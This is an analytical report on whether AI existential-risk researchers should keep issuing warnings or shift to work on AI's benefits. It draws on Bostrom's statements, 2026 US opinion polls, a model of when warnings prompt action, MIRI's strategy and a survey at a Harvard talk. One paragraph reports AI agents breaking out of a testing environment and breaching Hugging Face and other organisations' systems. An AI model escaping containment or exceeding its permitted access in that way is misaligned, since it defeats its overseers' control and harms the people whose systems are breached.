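# Should existential-risk researchers keep warning about AI or turn to its benefits?

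## What is the choice, and how did it arise?

A small group of researchers studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation or cripple it permanently. They must decide how to divide their effort between further warnings about the danger and making the outcome good if humanity avoids it. The question mattered little while most people treated the danger as science fiction. It became pressing in 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety and the White House issued an executive order on AI. Late that year Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry, said that concern should rise a little further and then level off. Other researchers think the warnings have not yet changed what governments and companies do.

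In this report, a warning is a public statement or publication meant to make its audience raise their estimate of a danger or give it higher priority. Concern is how likely and how important an audience thinks the danger is. People can hear of a danger without being concerned, and can be concerned without acting, so whether the warnings have worked may depend on whether one measures awareness, concern or action.

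### Catastrophe, hope and superintelligence

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Extinction is the obvious example, but in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists others in which people survive. A nuclear war might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. She also points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction counts as a catastrophe.

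Under Bostrom's definition, an existential risk must threaten premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) uses a variant of the totalitarian case to show why requiring permanence causes trouble. Suppose the regime takes over but leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, yet people had every reason to fear the takeover as they would fear extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

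Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 2 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 2, which is an existential catastrophe even though escape remains possible. If the regime then makes escape impossible, expected value drops from 2 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value jumps from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed calling this kind of jump an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that makes the long-term future far better than expected. Their example from the past is the origin of life, which may have enormously raised the expected value of the Earth's future.

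Superintelligence here means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It could produce either kind of event. Its builders might give it a goal that fails to capture what they wanted, and it might kill everyone in pursuing that goal. Or they might give it the goal they intended, and people might use it to cure disease, halt ageing and fend off other threats to civilisation.

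The two options overlap more than their names suggest. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition measures loss against the best future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. On that reading, a world that never builds superintelligence could suffer an existential catastrophe without any deaths. So even a researcher who aims only to reduce existential risk has a reason to care whether AI's benefits arrive.

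### Three decisions

The choice between warning about AI and turning to its benefits involves at least three questions, which people often treat as one: what to stress in public, what to research, and what speed of AI development to favour.

A public message uses up the audience's attention and the speaker's credibility, while research takes years of work. Researchers also have many other options besides writing warnings and planning for a good future. For example, they can work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its builders intend. Alignment research reduces existential risk without adding to anyone's concern. Companies and governments set the speed of AI development, and most researchers can contribute only advice or support for a policy.

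A person can hold an extreme view on one of these and an unexpected one on another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. A researcher could likewise, without contradiction, work full-time on how to share the wealth from AI, tell journalists that the danger is grave, and support a pause.

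The decisions affect one another. A public message that frightens enough people can slow or halt development, and progress in alignment changes what speed is wise. But evidence about one decision only partly settles the others. If audiences have stopped responding to warnings, that is a reason for researchers to change what they say, but not for companies to build faster.

### Bostrom's position in his own words

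Bostrom has answered all three questions at different times, and commentators have sometimes taken his answer to one as an answer to the rest.

Bostrom's earliest statement that the effort to draw attention to AI risk had succeeded comes from *Letter from Utopia*, a conversation with the writer Andy Fitch in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. The conversation is undated, but Fitch calls Robin Hanson's 2016 book on brain emulation new, so it probably took place that year or soon after. Bostrom said he had written *Superintelligence* to draw attention to the idea that successful AI research could bring an existential risk, to break the problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and to fill in a realistic picture of humanity's future. He counted the first aim as achieved because many people now took the problem seriously, including technical researchers, funders and other influential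 people in AI. He thought more concern was now less needed than ways to channel it constructively, which for him meant recruiting bright researchers to alignment and starting to think about policy.

He also wanted to prevent a situation in which AI developers felt that others were painting them as villains and united in denying any risk, so as to give no ammunition to "the fear-mongers". He said that this had not happened but remained a worry. Fitch suggested that readers who fully grasped the book's bleakest scenarios might have panicked, and Bostrom replied that panic "is not what we need".

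In the same conversation he complained that good outcomes were harder to convey than bad ones. Literature offers many persuasive dystopias but hardly any utopias where a reader would want to live permanently. He said his own work came largely from the sense that humanity could lose a huge prize, and that every precaution was worth taking because the future could be so good. His caution therefore rested on hope, which weakens any account in which Bostrom spent a decade on fear and then discovered optimism.

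Nick Bostrom shaped the present debate in a November 2023 interview with Florence Read for the British magazine UnHerd. He said public discussion had shifted radically within six to twelve months, mostly because people had seen for themselves how much OpenAI's language models improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought AI was more dangerous than most people had realised and that the best level of concern was slightly higher than the current one. But he wanted society to "reach the optimal level of concern and stop there". He worried that concern could rise past the level with the best expected outcome, for instance until nobody ever builds advanced AI. He called that result unlikely, though more likely than it had been a year before.

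In the same interview, he still took the dangers seriously. He called for alignment methods that would still work on systems smarter than their makers, and he welcomed testing models before release to see whether they would help someone make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He also wanted serious attention to the moral status of digital minds. He told Read that he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology, since a safe superintelligence could then handle the later dangers, but he added that people need time to prepare for AI itself.

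In about 2016 Bostrom thought that raising the level of concern was no longer the main need, but in 2023, after far more publicity, he thought that concern was still too low. He did not explain the difference. One likely reason is the audience: in 2016 he had AI specialists and their funders in mind, and in 2023 the general public and senior policymakers. Another is that the systems had improved, and a more capable technology may warrant more concern. Either way, the optimal level of concern can change. His "slightly greater" was a judgement about late 2023, and it can't be applied unchanged to a later year with stronger systems and a different public mood.

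Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and uses it well, then considers what would give life meaning once no practical task needs human effort. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describes the change of subject as one from an existential threat to an "existentialist" one. Bayesian Investor's pseudonymous review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), presumes that Bostrom had a strategic motive, which was to reduce the chance that fear of AI would end in something like the war on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. That guess fits the worry about overshoot that Bostrom had voiced months earlier. In Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, however, he says that the book "kind of forced itself to be written" and compares the work to clinging to a runaway beast. The remark does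 not refute the guess, since an author can have a motive and still lose control of a manuscript, but the book is poor evidence that he planned to change his message. It is better evidence about his research, though even there it only examines what would follow from success and does not claim that success is likely.

In interviews since then, Bostrom has expressed doubt more than a change of mind. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways* reports him telling *Wired* in 2024 that he still felt "very in the dark" after decades of work, and that it is hard to work out what makes things better or worse. Anyone who cites him as an authority for a change of course should give that admission some weight. Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom* is undated but later than the 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre Bostrom had founded. In it, he called the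 real difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication" and said it would have been better if his writing on existential risk had turned out to be wrong.

In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom leans towards reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, treats the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. The paper, however, takes only a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist, and leaves aside the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. When critics objected in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

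Bostrom does not call the risk small or ask for warnings to end in any of these statements. Even in the paper on timing, which is the most favourable to speed, he grants that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk". His wish for a ceiling on concern does not imply that he now thinks the danger has shrunk, though some readers have inferred this. The best level of concern depends on what additional concern would cause people to do, and one more frightening article can do no good even when the danger is very large.

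### What the case for a shift requires

The argument for moving researchers' effort from warnings to beneficial work is about marginal value, the good that one more unit of effort does given all the effort already made. Its defenders need to show that the people whose decisions matter are already highly concerned and that further warnings would add little. They also need to show that beneficial work is feasible and neglected, meaning it receives little effort relative to its size. In addition, they argue that alarm, which is strong concern combined with fear or urgency, does harm of its own.

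The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. High concern matters mainly as a reason to expect little from the next warning, but if legislators already believe in the danger and still do nothing, a warning that spells out a particular measure might achieve more than the early ones did. The argument needs the harms of alarm only if warnings still work, because those harms must then outweigh a real benefit. If warnings achieve nothing, any useful alternative is better, even if warnings do no harm. Neglect alone is weak evidence, since a problem may attract little effort because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Time freed from warning could also go to alignment rather than beneficial work, as Bostrom wanted when he spoke to Fitch.

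Even if all these claims were true, they would bear on what researchers say and study but would not settle how fast AI should be developed. The right speed depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger during a delay and on what people lose by waiting.

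## How widespread is concern about AI catastrophe today?

The case for moving effort away from warnings depends on concern already being high. A person can have heard the argument that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, believe it, rank it above other issues, or act on it. A large figure for one of these is not proof of a large figure for another. American pollsters produced many large figures in 2026, but almost all of them describe only Americans, so they are little guide to opinion in Europe or China. They do cover the voters of the country that can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic most directly.

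### Having heard the argument

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95 per cent of the 5,023 American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center in June 2025 had heard at least a little about AI. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 per cent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

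None of those questions was about catastrophe, and people can know a lot about chatbots without having heard the argument that AI might end civilisation. The concerns people raise unprompted are a better guide. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to give their main reason in their own words. The largest group in Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 27 per cent, said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18 per cent named misinformation, 17 per cent named people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent named crime and other malicious uses.

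Those who named control therefore made up about a tenth of all adults, and probably not all of them had an existential catastrophe in mind. The man Pew quotes to illustrate the category feared that society would regulate AI too slowly, and he did not mention machines pursuing their own goals.

Many people know the idea of a machine revolt from films. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also brought up *Terminator*, though his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. These films give viewers the idea that machines might kill everyone, but do little to explain how an AI could do so while pursuing a goal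 that its builders specified badly. So most Americans have probably heard of the danger, but far fewer have heard researchers' reasons for it.

### Believing it

Four polls from 2026 asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents one by the magazine *The Argument*. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes another, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The sample sizes for the last two come from news reports, Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* for Quinnipiac's and iDNES.cz's *Dvě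 třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* for ABC's.

| Source | Sample and date (2026) | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Blaze Media | 2,064 adults, 13 to 15 September | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
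| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24 to 27 September | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News | More than 2,500 adults, published 21 October | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Wording probably explains most of the spread. Quinnipiac's combined figure of 73 per cent is the easiest to misread, because "could potentially threaten" covers even remote possibilities. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since a respondent may think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned because it would be so terrible. The stricter answers are closer together. In the poll by *The Argument*, 27 per cent called extinction likely. In ABC's, 33 per cent saw a high risk, and in Politico's, 37 per cent called the risk significant or thought the outcome almost certain. So between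 a quarter and somewhat over a third of Americans tell pollsters that they take AI extinction seriously.

Some of these beliefs are probably shallow. If 17 per cent of adults sincerely believed that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, tens of millions of people would have an overwhelming reason to organise against it, and no movement on that scale has appeared. People who tick a box in an online survey may be expressing dislike of AI more than a considered forecast.

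Americans are also more likely to worry about other harms than about extinction. In ABC's poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of AI eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent of greater economic inequality. Fewer saw a high risk of extinction than of any of these. In a YouGov survey on technology in general, 41 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84 per cent for misinformation, 83 per cent for personal privacy and 79 per cent for children's development.

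Americans are more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 per cent chose humans against 33 per cent for agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Researchers who warn mainly about superintelligence escaping control are therefore addressing the less common of these two fears, though many people share it.

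Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to how concerned people are. In YouGov's technology survey, 43 per cent of respondents who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, and 51 per cent were not. Most people who have worked in technology have never studied AI, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers believe.

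### What raised concern

Bostrom credited the change in public discussion in 2023 to visible technical progress, and the longest series of polls fits his account for that year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) tracks the share of Americans since 2021 who say they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It then barely moved, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

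Progress in AI may not be the only cause of the jump. Well-known technologists also published open letters about the danger in 2023, so people saw better chatbots and heard more warnings in the same months. Pew's question is about daily life, so a respondent may have had homework or customer service in mind rather than catastrophe.

Concern does not seem to rise with every advance in AI. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, yet Pew's figure stayed flat. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent to 31 per cent over the same two years, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. People may have grown used to the technology, or found it useful enough to offset their worries.

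Pew's total stayed flat, but between 2023 and 2026 the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Jobs are a likely reason for the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Gallup also found that young adults became more pessimistic about jobs and about AI in general in the same year. This new worry is about careers, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to warnings about extinction.

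The clearest trend in concern about extinction is a growing political divide. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same technical progress, so either liberals drew a different lesson from it or they were listening to different people. ABC found a similar gap in October, when 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's poll found less division, with 17 per cent of both left and right thinking that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

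In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, adds that over several months, agents from major technology firms breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. Even so, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in late September, against 55 per cent in March according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The difference is within the September poll's margin of error of 3.5 points. The share had risen by 11 points in the year to March.

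The incidents could still have changed beliefs about catastrophe, which a question about daily life would not measure. They may also have changed which danger people think of first. Hacking topped ABC's list in October, but a single result cannot show whether that was a change.

September also brought a burst of warnings. Public First interviewed people for Politico while current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by saying that AI could kill everyone, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the results to warnings from industry figures. The poll may therefore have caught a temporary peak. But ABC's result, published five weeks later, was not far below Politico's on the stricter answers, so belief probably had not fallen sharply once the headlines passed.

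Using AI may also raise concern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. But frequent users differ from non-users in age, education and other ways, so their use of the tools may not explain their concern. Arguments, progress and incidents have overlapped too much for opinion polls to show how much each contributed to concern. Bostrom's explanation is plausible for 2023 but much weaker for later years.

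### Ranking it above other issues

The poll by *The Argument* is valuable because the same people answered questions about both the risk of extinction from AI and their top issues. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2 per cent were in both groups, so more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Most of the voters who did list AI apparently had other reasons, such as jobs.

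Those interviews ended in early June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, and AI has probably risen among people's concerns since. Later polls show strong feeling about AI policy but do not measure how AI ranks against other issues. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, whereas voters with one ballot must decide which issues matter most.

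Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. With existential risk, that crisis might be the catastrophe itself, which would leave voters no chance to respond. The abortion comparison works better for smaller disasters that leave people time to react.

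Voters also lack an obvious way to express the fear. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties will sensibly vote on something else. The truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* said there was nothing he could do to control AI. People like him may rank the issue low because they feel powerless, and more evidence of danger would not change that feeling.

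Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) says that the closest AI came to being on the ballot in the November 2026 midterm elections was through measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The dispute was local and practical, and voters backed restrictions in the vast majority of cases. However, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone, and some only changed zoning or approval rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit polls that big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

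Fear of extinction seems to have had little to do with public opposition to AI data centres. In March, 65 per cent of Americans opposed having one where they lived, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use. Such opposition could still slow AI development, which some people who fear a catastrophe will welcome. But it could fade if companies paid for their own power and water, and researchers can learn almost nothing from it about how voters rank the survival of humanity.

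### Acting on it

Many Americans say they would support strong measures. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue unabated. CBS found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, which is compatible with the other results because a pause need not be permanent.

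CBS also found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both AI to slow down and their country to stay ahead, and they have not had to choose between the two. The conflict matters because President Donald Trump gives competition with China as his reason for refusing to slow down.

Some of the strongest warnings in 2026 came from inside AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of new models. Blaze Media lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among those who agreed that the time had come to pace development. The same month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. OpenAI gave up a planned release, so the decision is better evidence of concern than an endorsement of Amodei's essay. But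 it covered only one of the company's own models and left rivals free to continue, and a company can hold back a model it has examined closely without accepting that AI threatens everyone.

The Los Angeles Times describes the industry's leaders as calling for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. The federal government has not acted on that call. Trump dismissed calls for more regulation and, ABC News reports, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal and external reviews but leaves enforcement to the companies it covers. Trump said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He later announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", so he does treat the technology as important.

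Congress has not acted, though members of both parties have proposed measures. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence. In October, Pointer judged none of the proposals likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the midterms. Responding to ABC's poll, a White House spokeswoman said Trump would keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers. According to iDNES.cz, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration's approach, especially its support for data centres. After the elections, Sanders argued that local votes against data centres justified a national ban on them.

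Nearly everyone has therefore heard of AI, and awareness of the idea that it might destroy humanity is probably high too. Many people believe it might, but far from everyone does, and the share of voters who treat extinction by AI as a top issue was tiny in June and has probably stayed small. At least one leading company has held back a model at its own expense, while the US government has produced a voluntary accord and no new law. The president calls the warnings a hoax and does not appear to believe them, so at least one person whose decisions matter greatly is less concerned than the case for turning to AI's benefits assumes.

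## Does another warning still reduce the risk?

Another warning reduces existential risk only if it makes other people more concerned, their concern leads to action, and that action makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Its value is therefore the concern it adds, times the action each unit of concern produces, times the risk each unit of action removes.

The concern a warning raises, the action that concern produces, and the risk that action removes can each shrink or grow. Speakers add little concern when they address people who already agree with them, and more when they reach a new audience or present new facts. Concerned voters get little action from a legislature whose leaders refuse to hold a vote, and may get more after an election. A law that requires safety tests can remove a lot of risk if it comes before dangerous models exist, but hardly any once the public can download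 one.

### The argument from declining marginal value

The first warnings about a danger reach many people who have never thought about it, and some of them are easy to convince. Later warnings increasingly reach people who have already accepted or rejected the argument, and few of them will change their minds. So each warning adds less concern than the one before. If action rises in proportion to concern, and risk falls in proportion to action, each warning also removes less risk than the one before. Eventually an hour of a researcher's time does more good on other work, even if the danger is as great as ever and another warning would still help a little.

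Bostrom reasoned roughly this way about AI specialists and their funders when he told Fitch that the field now needed direction more than attention. William MacAskill, a philosopher who wants more work on making the future good, applies similar reasoning to all work on survival. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he writes that AI safety has become less neglected because it has gained much attention and investment in the last few years.

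MacAskill also gives a reason to expect attention to keep coming without researchers' help: most people really do not want to die. He estimates that Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A "warning shot", a smaller disaster that shows people the danger, could lead more of them to act on this desire to survive. If people will be persuaded by events anyway, a researcher's warning today adds little. But the same desire could also be a reason to keep warning, because people might do a great deal once somebody convinces them that AI threatens their lives. A warning shot might never come, or might come too late for anyone to respond.

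Bostrom told UnHerd that technical progress did most to change public discussion in 2023. If so, warnings contributed less to the rise in concern than you might expect from their number, and concern might keep rising without them as AI improves. But polls were flat over the next two years, which makes it less likely that concern would keep rising without warnings.

The argument's weakest assumption is that action rises in proportion to concern. When only a tenth of a legislature's members are worried, they don't have the votes to pass a law.

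### When action depends on a threshold

An example with invented numbers shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that the concern of some audience runs from 0 to 1, and that after n equally good warnings it stands at

C = 0.8(1 − e^(−n/10))

where e is about 2.718. Concern rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 0.8, because some people will never be convinced. The first warning raises it by 7.6 points out of 100. The twenty-first raises it from 69.2 to 70.2, or by about 1.0. If action rose in proportion to concern, the twenty-first warning would do about a seventh as much good as the first.

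Now suppose that a government passes a strict law only when concern is so widespread that most legislators feel safe voting for it. Let the chance of action be

P = 1/(1 + e^(−20(C − 0.7)))

This chance stays close to zero while concern is well below 0.7, reaches one half at 0.7 and climbs more slowly after that.

| Warning | Concern it adds (points) | Chance of action it adds (points) | Chance of action afterwards |
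|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.6 | 0.0003 | almost 0% |
| 11th | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 21st | 1.0 | 5.1 | 51% |
| 31st | 0.4 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 41st | 0.1 | 0.4 | 85% |

The twenty-first warning adds far less concern than the first but thousands of times as much chance of action. If the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the twenty-first warning removes about half a point of risk and the first removes practically none. Falling gains in concern therefore do not imply falling gains in safety. (The first warning was not wasted, of course, since the twenty-first could not have worked without the twenty before it.)

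The example shows only that this can happen. With the threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.7, the government would almost certainly have acted already, and the twenty-first warning would add only 0.05 points to the chance of action. With the threshold at 0.9, it would add about 0.3 points, and no number of warnings could raise the chance above 12 per cent. Nobody has measured the real threshold or how close concern is to it, so people who say that one more warning could prompt action, or that warnings have already achieved all they can, are guessing.

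There is probably also more than one threshold of concern. A company may delay a model when concern is still too low to persuade a legislature to require safety tests, and a worldwide ban would take more concern than required tests. In 2026, concern in the United States was evidently high enough to produce a voluntary accord. Someone who wants only modest rules may have good reason to stop warning and start drafting them, while someone who thinks only a ban will work has good reason to keep warning.

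### MIRI's strategy

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works and Soares is president, think that only a worldwide halt will work. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says it aims to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, everywhere. The institute had worked mainly on alignment, but it said in an accompanying update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. This change of course was close to the opposite of the one Bostrom recommended.

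MIRI bases its strategy on the expectation that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they come to understand that building misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their children. Policymakers usually compromise, and MIRI fears that ordinary politics would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive. On this view, a moderately worried legislature would pass moderate laws, which would be too weak to prevent extinction.

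Both parts of "if and only if" are open to doubt. A leader might fully understand the danger and still refuse to stop, for fear that another country would go ahead. And governments might restrict AI for another reason, such as cyberattacks, in ways that also lower existential risk. Partial concern is also useful to MIRI. While working towards a shutdown, MIRI asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later.

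MIRI also argues that its warnings differ from the ones people have already heard. It says many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a watered-down version in public. If that is right, counting warnings is misleading, because an audience may have heard twenty cautious statements and hardly any blunt ones. When several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic to save its credibility, it replied that plenty of groups were already doing that, and that only the full message could justify measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

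The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the next year. Bostrom objected to the title. "Even more probable is that if nobody builds it, everyone dies!" he told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. Taking the person-affecting view again, he meant that people have always died and that AI might greatly extend their lives. His retort works better against a permanent ban than against MIRI's position, since MIRI also wants humanity to build such systems once it knows how to do so safely. But people who die during a long halt would still lose the chance of a longer life, and a full account of a warning's value has to subtract that loss from the benefit of the risk it removes.

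### A survey at a Harvard talk

MIRI admits that it is hard to measure how well its articles, podcasts and interviews work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is one of the few attempts to measure the effect of a single warning. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more.

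Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended; 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

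The average estimate among those 89 people rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The size of the change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard or read about the argument.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
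| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The result for experts depends on just two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. But with ten people, the drop could easily be due to chance.

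The pattern fits the argument from declining marginal value. The groups began with similar estimates, so familiarity with the argument probably limited the change, rather than a higher starting estimate that left less room to rise. The similar starting points also raise a little doubt about whether warnings persuade people, since attendees who had heard a great deal about the danger did not think it more likely than those who had heard a little. That may only reflect who chose to attend a talk with such a title.

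The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk had not impressed them, the average change is too high.

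Kestin and Soares also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident in them, which they take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. A persuasive but mistaken talk could have the same effect. This audience was also already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent.

Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a long, serious presentation can raise the concern of people who know little about the subject, at least for an evening. Nobody asked the audience later whether the change had lasted or whether they had acted on it, for example by writing to a legislator. The share who agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, because nearly everyone had agreed beforehand.

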